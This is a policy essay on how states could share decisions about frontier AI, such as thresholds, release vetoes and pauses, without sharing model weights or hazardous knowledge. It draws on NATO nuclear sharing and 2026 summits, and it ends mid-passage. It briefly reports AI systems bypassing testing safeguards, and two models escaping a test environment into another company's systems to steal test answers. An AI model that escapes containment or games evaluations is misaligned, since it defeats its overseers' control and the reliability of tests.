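# Sharing decisions about frontier AI without sharing dangerous capabilities

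## The proposal to share decisions about AI without sharing the AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. The companies and their home governments also make most of the decisions about them, including whether to train a larger one, what tests it must pass, who may use it and when to withdraw it. These decisions affect other states, and in 2026 many of them asked for a part in making them. A common objection is that including more decision-makers would also enable more people to build or misuse dangerous AI. One answer is to give other states a part in the decisions without giving them the models.

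A developer makes a model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips. The program processes a very large body of text and other data, and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve the model's output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model.

A leak of model weights is hard to undo. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and the copy works just as well. Whoever holds it can run it out of reach of the developer's logs, filters and account bans, and can train it further until it answers requests that the developer had taught it to refuse. The developer cannot cancel the copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card. Download figures for models whose weights were published on purpose give an idea of what a recall would involve. *Options and Motivations for International AI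 Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, puts downloads of open-source models in the hundreds of millions, across more than 150 countries. The risk from a leak is somewhat limited because a frontier model needs expensive hardware to run, which rules out most individuals, though not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Newer models also overtake a stolen copy, although its dangerous abilities do not shrink.

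### What could spread

Weights are the most obvious thing for a developer to protect, but its training methods need protection too. These include the choice of data, the order in which it is used and the training settings, as well as knowledge of which promising ideas failed. A rival who learns these methods still needs chips, data and skilled staff, so the harm comes more slowly than with stolen weights. It may last longer, though, because a good method also helps with the next model. Even a hint that a certain approach worked saves a competitor from trying the others.

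Hazardous knowledge is information that itself helps someone cause serious harm, such as an unpatched software flaw or a step in making a weapon. People can use it without chips or a model, and it may fit on a page. A software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the fix, but a weapon-making step stays useful. Hazardous knowledge matters for shared decisions because safety testing produces it. A tester who proves that a model can write a working attack on a piece of software now has that attack, and it will stay in the test records unless someone removes it.

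A state could keep its model's weights in a guarded data centre and still spread dangerous information through a test report. But it could remove the sensitive details and share the report with many governments without sharing the weights.

### Benefits, use, possession and a say

Much of the discussion about "sharing AI" conflates several things. Clare and colleagues, who summarise work at the research organisation GovAI, sort the sharing of AI's benefits into three kinds: development resources (computing power, training programmes, datasets, information about how to train models), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. They are concerned with who gains from AI, which is a separate question from who makes decisions about it. A state might receive any of the four things below, which concern decision-making, without the others.

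| What a state receives | Example | What could spread with it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share in benefits | Part of the profits from AI, or a grant from a fund | Little beyond money | The payer |
| Use of a model | Paid or subsidised access over the internet | Whatever harmful help the model gives its users | The developer or its home government |
| Possession of a model | A copy of the weights | Everything the model can do, and whatever the new owner adds | Nobody, once copies exist |
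| A decision right | A vote on whether a model may go on sale | Whatever the voters must learn in order to decide | Whoever granted it, unless a law or treaty protects it |

A decision right is a recognised power to affect a decision, from a right to be consulted to a vote or a veto. A holder is a state, body or group of citizens that has a decision right.

Sharing money is the safest option but does the least for a state that wants influence. Clare and colleagues note that sharing proceeds gives recipients the most freedom in how they spend, but may do nothing to satisfy their wish to take part in AI development. Sharing development resources would do more to satisfy that wish, but they see a risk that it would spread powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses. Sharing access to finished systems falls between the two. It may be relatively easy to arrange, but it needs careful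 rules against misuse and can leave the recipient dependent on a supplier state that may later use that dependence as leverage.

That last risk has already materialized. According to the European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026), the US government issued a directive in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Forum campaigns for European technological autonomy, so it had an interest in emphasizing the case. Still, the case shows that foreign customers who could use the models but had no decision right could lose access through a government in which they had no say.

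### The dispute

The argument over shared decisions has three steps, each a reply to the one before.

Opponents of wider participation argue that if a single leak of weights is permanent, the risk depends on the chance that anyone entrusted with them fails, which rises quickly with the number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that each state holding a dangerous item has a 1 per cent chance of losing it each year, and that the losses are independent. With n states, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n. That is about 5 per cent a year for five states, 28 per cent for 32 states, and 86 per cent for all 193 members of the United Nations. Real states differ in how well they keep secrets, and a spy service would target the weakest first.

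Opponents can add that holders of a vote need information to decide well, so they will ask to see evidence, and the most persuasive evidence of danger is often dangerous itself. A state that can veto a model's release may also offer to lift the veto in exchange for technology, so a right meant to give it a say in safety could become a way to get the weights. Clare and colleagues warn that, in addition to the risk of misuse, wider access could intensify competition and make AI development less safe.

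Defenders of shared decisions reply that the n in the formula is the number of states that hold the dangerous item, which need not be the number that vote. Thirty-two governments could decide whether a model goes on sale while the weights stay on one developer's servers and a handful of examiners see the sensitive test results. Parliaments vote on nuclear arsenals without seeing the design of a warhead. Voters need the examiners' findings, for example that the model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, that the safeguards stop most attempts, and that the examiners are fairly sure of the first point and less sure of the second. Such findings would give an attacker very little help. Examiners who need to try the model can do so through structured access, meaning controlled use through an interface or in a supervised setting, without a copy of the weights. Some decision rights,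 such as a government's right to keep a product out of its market, can be exercised without any technical information.

The third step goes against this separation. A holder who sees only a summary depends on whoever wrote it. If the developer chose the tests, ran them and described the results, the holder can vote but cannot identify what the tests left out, and a vote against the official advice will look like guesswork. Such participation is nominal, because the holder has a formal role that cannot change the outcome. The problem is worse when the holder also has no means of its own to fall back on, since a developer or host state then loses little by ignoring the vote. Even the European Union, with its large market and its own AI law, has had difficulty getting access to models.

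Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, told a United Nations summit in November that countries unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect their people, according to the Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). On that view, a share in decisions about AI is of little use to a state that doesn't understand the systems.

Giving holders more information makes their vote more meaningful, but it also exposes more people to material that could leak. How much these two aims conflict depends on how much of the information needed to judge a decision could also be used to do harm. This overlap probably varies between decisions. To set the level of danger at which sales must stop, a holder needs general descriptions of harm and some sense of how reliable the tests are. To judge whether a model's safeguards against weapons questions are good enough, a sceptical holder may want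 to read the attempts that got through, which are the same records an attacker would want.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026 the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal to companies and governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories say that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they make three requests.

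Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Members of the United Nations should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification that developers and states follow the rules, and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

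The signatories do not ask anyone to hand over weights or training methods. Evaluators would gain insight into the AI, while states would receive standards, incident reports and a meeting. That is close to the separation that defenders of shared decisions have in mind, but nobody has said how much access is "sufficient". Convening states is also less than letting them decide, and the signatories do not say whether the assembled governments could stop a model, delay it or only discuss it. They commit only to exploring the institution.

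The European Commission and 20 countries signed at the launch: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. More than half are European, two are in sub-Saharan Africa, and none is in Latin America or the Caribbean. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and listed the large AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. The call stayed open, and *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November. A country's absence in September is therefore weak evidence about its position now.

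The absence of the United States and China matters most, because the decisions to be shared are mostly theirs. The Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports that in the same month President Donald Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. A voluntary code gives other states no role in the decisions.

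Developing countries also complained that month about who writes the rules. At a Security Council session on AI, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, objected to developing countries being given standards they had too little part in writing and being mere users of technology from elsewhere. Khalilur Rahman, foreign minister of Bangladesh, asked who designs the technology, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports both statements.

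### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the United Nations took up the subject on 23 November at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which more than 250 delegates attended. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. A few days earlier, his envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure, rather than a treaty or regulation. This makes it easier to accept, but it would not in itself give any state power over a developer in another country.

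Mottley went further. She said small states often have no chance to put their view on the rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She agreed, when asked, that a frontier AI company should be liable if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados needed a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She said the switch had to be a condition of the sale. This is a clear but narrow decision right, and it requires no knowledge of weights or methods. Barbados could stop its own use of a model, but the switch would not stop an agent run from another country from attacking a Barbadian bank, and it would give Barbados no say in whether the company should have released the model. In a video message, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested that companies should have to agree to the principles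 of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government had signed the call.

Most of the other requests were for AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for capacity-building. Gill illustrated the need by pointing out that many countries cannot test models that others have built. He also cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income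 countries have six.

Testing capacity belongs partly under both headings. A country that can test a model in its own languages gains a technical skill and evidence for its decisions that no outside summary could supply. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and Guterres pointed to a brief from a UN-backed scientific panel on the value of such tests. Testing requires only the use of a model, so it could answer some of the complaint about votes without insight at little risk to the weights.

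In these accounts, nobody at Bridgetown asked for a copy of a frontier model. But Xinhua reports that Mottley wanted all countries to be able to build AI on their own terms, as well as test and use it. That is a request for capability, even if the shared chips would be modest compared with those used to train a frontier model. Governments that want both a vote on AI decisions and an AI industry of their own may not accept the vote as a substitute for the industry.

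## Choosing what kind of decision right to grant

A government that wants a say in frontier AI has to choose which decisions it wants to influence and how much power it wants over each. A right to comment on safety thresholds and a veto over training runs are both decision rights, but they require very different knowledge, and only the veto lets the government stop a training run.

### The decisions that states could share

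The earliest decision is where to set risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, hold a model back or stop work. Thresholds apply to models that do not exist yet, so states can argue about them without seeing anyone's test results.

The next option is the right to approve or refuse a training run. If a state refuses, the weights are never created and so can't be stolen. But the state has no model to test at this point, so it has to judge from the developer's plans, the amount of computing power and the behaviour of earlier models. The plans may contain training methods that a rival would like to have.

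A decision about release can draw on test results. The US government already exercises a right over release in practice. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers, after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. But a right over release does not cover models that a developer keeps for itself. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a right over release would not have given other states any say over it.

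States could also help decide which safeguards a developer must maintain, such as filters on questions about weapons. This probably takes the most continuous attention, since users may find a way around a filter that worked a month earlier. A pause is broader than a refusal to release one model because it halts work at several developers at once, and its terms have to cover how it ends. States could also review incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, and a reviewer could have asked why OpenAI noticed so late.

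### The forms a right can take

Each of these decisions can go with a weaker or a stronger right.

| Right | How it works | What the holder can stop or start | How others can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The developer or its home government must ask for the holder's view before deciding | Stops nothing; may win a delay or a change of mind | Ask too late, or ignore the answer |
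| Agenda-setting | The holder can put a question before the body that decides | Starts a debate, with no promise of a result | Discuss the question without deciding it |
| Vote | The holder's choice counts towards a total | Stops or starts an action if enough others agree | Weight the votes, or move the decision to another body |
| Veto | The action needs the holder's consent | Stops an action; starts nothing | Rename the action, carry it out in secret or abroad, or put pressure on the holder |
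| Automatic trigger | Crossing a measured threshold brings a consequence that the parties agreed earlier | Starts a pause or an inspection without a fresh vote | Keep the result just under the line, or avoid measuring |
| Later review | The holder examines a decision or incident afterwards | Starts an inquiry, a penalty or a change of rules; cannot undo a leak | Fail to report, or withhold records |

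The power of a vote depends on how the body counts votes. If the body must decide unanimously, every vote is also a veto. If a simple majority is enough and one member has more than half the votes, everyone else has only a right to be heard.

A veto preserves whatever happens by default, so two treaties could both promise "a veto for every member" and have opposite effects. If a model must stay off the market until every member consents, a single worried government can block its release. If the developer may release the model unless every member agrees to stop it, a single government friendly to the developer can ensure that the release goes ahead.

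With automatic triggers, governments agree in advance on what will require action. They might agree that a developer must pause when its model passes a certain score on a test of weapons knowledge. Governments don't vote again when a model reaches that score, so none can trade its vote for technology, and none needs to see the test questions. Most of the influence then belongs to whoever chose the score and whoever runs the test. A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. For example, a limit on the computing power used in training would not catch a developer that reached the same ability with less computing power and better methods. Different rights can also be combined. The meeting of states proposed in the September call, to be held when models cross agreed thresholds, would be a trigger that leads only to consultation.

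### Refusing takes less detail than directing

A right to withhold consent is much easier to separate from dangerous information than a right to direct research, because the holder can decide using estimates of the chance p that a release causes a disaster, the loss L if it does, and the benefit B of going ahead. Refusal makes sense when p × L is greater than B, which means p is greater than B/L. If the loss would be 200 times the benefit, the holder should refuse whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.5 per cent.

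Suppose examiners the holder trusts estimate the chance at between 2 and 5 per cent. The holder can refuse without knowing which weapon the model could help with, or how. If the examiners' range is instead 0.1 to 3 per cent, the holder can withhold consent until the developer produces better evidence. In both cases the developer, which already has the details, has to prove safety.

A government that directs research has a harder task, because it must choose among many possible plans and estimate how each would change the risk and the benefit. To do this, its officials need to know the developer's training methods, which they can then pass on to their own country's AI programme.

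The calculation that favors refusal assumes that waiting does little harm, which may be false if the model would speed up medical research or help repair software flaws. A refusal also does less good if a rival is about to release a similar model, and the holder needs information about the rival to judge whether that is so. Attaching conditions to consent requires more information too. A holder that says "we will consent if you retrain the model to refuse these questions" has to find out whether retraining works and what it would cost. With enough conditions, a veto becomes a right to direct research and requires the same information.

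### NATO and the bomb

NATO faced a similar problem from the 1950s. Its European members depended on American nuclear weapons and wanted a say in decisions about them. The United States wanted to satisfy its allies without creating more nuclear powers.

The fullest account is Alberque (2017), *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. Alberque headed an arms control section at NATO and wrote in a personal capacity to defend the arrangements against a Russian charge that they were illegal, so the archival detail comes with a favourable interpretation.

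In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe, and by 1960 there were thousands. The warheads stayed in American custody, with the host country's consent. Only the US president could release them to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American. Crews could fit and arm them only after that release.

American officials first tried to give NATO allies a share in the weapons themselves. In December 1960 they proposed the Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet under NATO command with crews of mixed nationality. President Kennedy settled on surface ships in 1963. The force was mainly meant to give West Germany a greater say and remove any reason for it to build its own bomb. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the weapons.

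The plan divided the alliance. France thought it would strengthen American leadership. Britain disliked the idea of West Germany having access to nuclear weapons in peacetime, and in January 1965 it proposed a rival fleet that President Johnson considered unworkable. The Soviet Union said it would treat creating any such force as a hostile act. Its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had explained in 1963 that the American veto did not reassure Moscow because he expected West Germany to press for replacing unanimity with majority decisions, which would remove the veto. When several states own a weapon together, changing the voting rules can transfer control of it.

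The alternative was what officials called "software", meaning consultation, planning and training, rather than the "hardware" of a shared fleet. The allies had begun this at Athens in May 1962 with guidelines on when they would consult one another about using nuclear weapons. The communiqué, reproduced in NATO's anniversary booklet of archive documents, *Nuclear Planning Group*, promised procedures for all members to exchange information on the role of nuclear weapons in the alliance's defence. *The Special Committee*, a secret paper by the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau (Hughes, 1966), found that the Athens guidelines and the steps that followed had not led to meaningful consultation.

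Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, therefore proposed a small committee of defence ministers in May 1965. His proposal led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO founded in December 1966. The group first met in Washington in April 1967.

### What the allies learned and what they changed

Hughes recorded what McNamara's committee told its members. In November 1965 McNamara described the nuclear stocks in Europe by type, country and the nationality of the forces that would deliver them, and gave the number and explosive power of American strategic weapons. In February 1966 American officials explained to ministers from the other four countries in the planning group (Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey) how they assessed the Soviet threat and then bought, deployed and targeted strategic weapons. In April NATO commanders reviewed the tactical weapons available for a battlefield,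 and the British presented lessons from war games held in Germany.

These were closely held secrets, but nothing in Hughes's account of the briefings concerns how to build a warhead. Ministers could discuss whether NATO had enough weapons and when it might use them without learning anything that would help their own physicists build one.

There is less evidence of what the allies changed. At the February meeting the non-nuclear members sought three assurances: that an attack on them would bring a timely nuclear response, that nobody would start a nuclear war too early, especially from their territory, and that the allies would share the risk of devastation as equally as possible. McNamara said after the first session that he had learned more about his colleagues' views in those three hours than in the previous five years. In April the ministers agreed, as a point of doctrine, that it was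 hard to predict whether NATO would gain by using tactical nuclear weapons first in anything short of general war, because of fallout on allied territory and the danger of escalation.

The allies also changed the committee. McNamara had wanted four or five members and got ten. The Dutch insisted that the inner planning group include a smaller country, so the ministers drew lots for the place, and Turkey won it. When Britain proposed in July 1966 to remove shared ownership from the new group's mandate, West Germany agreed only after being assured that the record would show ministers had not ruled the subject out. This was a small use of agenda-setting power to keep the question open.

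The committee could only make recommendations. Hughes reported no case in which the United States moved a weapon or changed a target because an ally objected. He wrote before the Nuclear Planning Group existed, so his view that such a group could satisfy West Germany was a forecast.

The decision to fire stayed with the president. American law had required this since 1946, and William Foster, the chief American arms control negotiator, told Dobrynin in 1966 that the United States would never give up its veto over the use of its own weapons. The one partial exception was some tactical weapons on West German soil under "two-key" control, which meant both governments had to act before anyone could fire them. West Germany could block their use but could not fire them alone.

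The Nuclear Planning Group has since become more inclusive. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, updated in May 2026, only seven allies sat on the group at a time in its early years, three of them in rotation. Rotation ended in 1979, and every ally except France, which chooses to stay out, is now a member. The group decides by consensus, so each member can block a common policy. The United States chairs the senior group that advises the NPG. NATO says the group gives the allies political control of all aspects of its nuclear deterrent under all circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the US president's sole power to release US nuclear weapons.

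### A treaty that separated consultation from control

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty wrote the distinction between hardware and software into law. Article I bars states with nuclear weapons from transferring the weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from receiving either.

A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have gone much further, denying non-nuclear states any right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. American officials feared that this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements as well as the fleet. In September 1966, negotiators from the two countries spent about a week in New York going through the text word by word. According to Alberque, the Soviet side dropped its bans on participation, on access, and on sharing information about the use of the weapons. The American side accepted a ban on transfers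 through a group of states, which ruled out the Multilateral Force. The two governments understood that the treaty would permit whatever it did not prohibit, including consultation and planning.

That January, President Johnson had written to the Soviet leadership that proliferation occurs when a non-nuclear state gets its own nuclear weapons, or the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear power. Under this definition, giving an ally only a veto over firing is not proliferation. An equivalent rule for AI would let any number of states block a model's release, but would forbid transferring its weights, or the power to run it without its owner's agreement.

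The negotiators also agreed that the treaty would not govern control of the weapons in a general war. Designers of an AI treaty would have to decide whether its decision rights still apply in an emergency, when they would matter most.

### How well did it work?

Alberque considers the arrangement a success on every count: West Germany got a voice without getting a bomb, the alliance held together, and the superpowers concluded a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the anniversary booklet, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, wrote that the alliance had eleven types of nuclear system in Europe in 1971 and one in 2017, and called the group indispensable to the reduction. The end of the Cold War is an obvious alternative explanation.

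West Germany may have settled for consultation because it had no better option. Its defence minister said in November 1965 that no country could depend entirely on others' decisions for its security, and German officials repeated for months that consultation was not enough. The pressure then faded, but Hughes gave several reasons that had little to do with the committee: the fear of war in Europe had lessened, Germans wanted better relations with the East, France was hostile to a shared force, and the other allies were unenthusiastic. Britain and France had satisfied their wish for a nuclear role by building weapons.

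Russia told a treaty conference in 2015 that NATO breaches Articles I and II when it trains non-nuclear allies to use nuclear weapons and includes them in planning. Alberque's records are strong evidence that Soviet negotiators knew of these arrangements and allowed them. Still, both sides understood the line between consultation and control in 1966, and fifty years later it was in dispute.

In these records, non-nuclear allies learned a great deal and gained some influence over doctrine. Nothing in them suggests that the briefings helped any of these allies move closer to building a bomb. The allies gained no power to order the weapons' use and only limited power to prevent it.

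The comparison with AI is weaker in several places. West Germany hosted American warheads and would have been the battlefield, so the United States needed its cooperation. Most states host no frontier models and supply nothing that a developer can't get elsewhere. NATO's members had a treaty and a common enemy, whereas the two countries that lead in AI are rivals. The weapons belonged to a government, while companies own frontier models and release new ones every few months. NATO took about a decade to settle its nuclear consultation, and developers would release several generations of AI models in that time. Briefings are also riskier for AI, because knowing how many warheads are in Italy doesn't help anyone build one, but a detailed account of what a model can do may contain hazardous knowledge.

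### Control rights as a share of power

The NATO record suggests that Washington had reasons besides secrecy to withhold a stronger right. Needing an ally's permission to fire reduces a president's power, even if the ally learns no secrets.

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Justen's examples of power-sharing include handing over model weights, offensive military technology, and a veto over important decisions to develop or deploy frontier AI. Sharing weights reveals far more secret information than granting a veto, but both shift power because they leave the giver less free to act. Justen calls the line between benefit-sharing and power-sharing fuzzy. A seat on an advisory panel is a benefit, but it becomes a share of power as the panel gains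 authority over real decisions.

So a government could accept that shared decisions need not spread dangerous capabilities, and still refuse to share decisions. Justen thinks the United States might agree to share them if it wanted a large concession in return, such as China ending its development of the most advanced AI. Money and access to American models might not be enough to persuade China, because it would fear that the United States could later break its promises and keep sole control of a decisive technology. A share in control would be a better guarantee, though an imperfect one. Justen adds that a country far enough ahead in AI might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences, and does not claim to have a solution.

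### What the current proposals would grant

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote in favour of being able to slow AI development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* (2026) treated the statements as a joint demand for an international body, but only OpenAI asked for one.

*Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's statement of 8 June (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), says there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to let the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed. The statement doesn't specify members, a voting rule or means of enforcement, so the organisation could be either a council of governments with power to order a pause or a forum where a few companies compare plans.

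In September, OpenAI became more specific about what should trigger a slowdown, but not about which body should be responsible. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wants governments to use compatible international standards to set shared safety thresholds for when and how development should slow or stop. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*, reports that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce such thresholds. This is close to an automatic trigger. The choice of enforcer matters because other states gain no decision right if an auditor chosen by the company applies the threshold.

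Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a few days before OpenAI's June statement, proposes no international body. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verified slowdown or temporary pause, and expects it would join one if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but leaves all three open. Because the pause depends on several leading developers in several countries agreeing to stop under the same conditions, any of them could in effect prevent it by refusing. Anthropic wants people outside AI companies to take part in the deliberation, which is consultation, but it does not offer other governments a vote. Neither does "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. Nolan reports that the signatories asked the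 US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), they are meant to assess evidence and build agreement between countries. Both give states a chance to be heard, and the Dialogue may help them set an agenda, but neither is tasked with stopping a model. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a global citizens' assembly set the pace instead of governments or companies.

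Ownership is another way to share decisions. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* recommends that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can, have shareholders from many countries. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote on its directors, so owning shares could bring some influence as well as profit. But a government with a 1 per cent holding would have little chance of stopping a release that the other owners wanted.

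The most detailed voting scheme is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a research note whose author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It describes a single international project whose members would be banned from frontier training outside it. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought explains elsewhere that the arrangement is meant to give the other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the United States to run the project day to day.

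The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so it could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these alone, because the others would hold only 48 per cent of the votes. No other country could block one alone, but any four of the other founders could together. The note's list of major decisions includes deployment, the release of weights and the basic aims that the project trains into its models. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could apparently approve one by itself.

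The founders could also enforce their rights physically, because all of them would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The note leaves open whether one founder could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could halt work that every other member had voted to continue, a far stronger right than its vote. The project would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them among the founders so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Taken literally, that rule would let six of the eight other founders unlock the weights without the United States. The designers would have to match each founder's share in the encryption to its voting power, or other states could use a safeguard against American defection to get the model.

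Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access to its models and 10 per cent of the equity between them. Half of that equity would be split equally, about 0.03 per cent each for 180 countries, and the other half by population. The note concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some meaningful international governance of AGI.

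## Deciding what the holders must be told and writing the briefing

NATO's non-nuclear ministers learned how many American warheads were in Europe and how Washington chose its targets, but nothing about how to build a bomb. Separating the two kinds of information was fairly easy because they were in different documents. A risk briefing summarizes a frontier model's risks, safeguards and uncertainties but omits hazardous knowledge. The same test record often contains both, so the writer has to go through the evidence item by item.

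### From the decision to the facts

It helps if the writer first states the decision in a sentence, with the options and a date, and then works back to the evidence. "Should the developer release this model in March with its present safeguards?" is a better guide to what matters than "Is the model safe?"

Next, the writer lists the facts that would change a holder's vote if they had turned out differently. The list includes whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. It usually omits which of several equally deadly agents the model has the most information about, so no one has to argue about whether to keep that detail secret.

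The writer then marks as hazardous any fact that would spare an attacker time, money or failed attempts. Finally, the writer finds a safe substitute for each marked fact, which is a statement that would support the same vote but give an attacker little or no help.

| Decision | Facts that could change it | Hazardous part | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set a risk threshold | How much harm each level of ability could do; how well tests measure it | Worked examples of attacks | The scale of harm and the skill an attacker would need |
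| Whether to allow a training run | Likely abilities; security of the weights | Training methods; gaps in security | A forecast range, the computing power, and examiners' rating of the security |
| Whether to release a model | Chance of serious harm; benefits; reliability of the tests | Test transcripts | Success rates with and without safeguards; the tests' error rates |
| Which safeguards to require | How often each one fails, and against whom | The requests that got through | Failure rates, and the hours a skilled attacker needed |
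| Whether to start or end a pause | Whether the agreed condition holds; whether rivals have stopped | The research results behind the alarm | Examiners' finding on each condition |
| Whether to act after an incident | What happened; how long it went unnoticed; whether it could recur | Any flaw still open | A timeline, the sectors affected and the date of the fix |

The substitutes listed for safeguards are probably the weakest in the table. A failure rate of 5 per cent could mean 20 unrelated lapses or one trick that works every time, and these need different remedies. A briefing can state which it is without describing the trick.

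Examiners can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous result instead of explaining it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that such an attack is very easy to check, because it runs in a few hours and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys. Handing over the code would also hand over the attack, but a government that doubts the result could generate its own key and challenge the examiners to recover it. If they succeed, the government knows that the attack works without learning how. This doesn't help with an attack that makes code-breaking somewhat faster but is still too slow to run. According to the same post, even a computer-checked proof of such a result often needs a human expert to confirm that it proves the right thing, and that expert would have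 to read the proof.

When a fact has no adequate substitute, the writer can show it to fewer people, wait until a software fix makes it harmless, or tell holders that the briefing leaves something out and what kind of information it is.

Before the tests begin, holders should agree on which facts they must be told. If the developer draws up the list afterwards, it can leave out a question because the answer is awkward. Holders may also need different lists. A government whose banks run a certain program needs to know about a flaw in it, while a government that has never bought the program can vote without knowing about the flaw.

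### One finding in three versions

Suppose that examiners test an invented model, Larch, on an invented task. The version for a cleared examiner, someone with permission to see everything, might read:

> Larch's task was to take control of a replica of a water company's pumping network within two hours. It succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts with safeguards off and in 3 of 40 with safeguards on. All three successes with safeguards on used the method in record 17. Larch entered through flaw F in control software W. The maker has confirmed the flaw and expects to ship a fix on 2 June. The transcripts, requests and settings are attached. Examiner D dissents on the grounds that two hours is too short and a patient attacker would succeed more often.

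A government with a vote on release would get this:

> Larch can break into a realistic copy of a water company's control network. It succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts without safeguards and 3 of 40 with them. All three used the same method, which the developer has not yet blocked. Larch used an unpatched flaw in control software, and the software's maker expects to release a fix on 2 June. In trials, our test flagged eight of ten models with this ability and wrongly flagged about one safe model in ten. Three of four examiners would accept the remaining risk after the fix. The fourth would not, because more attempts might succeed without the two-hour limit. We have removed the software's name, the flaw, the method and the transcripts. Your cyber security agency can ask us whether the software is in use in your country.

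And the public would get this:

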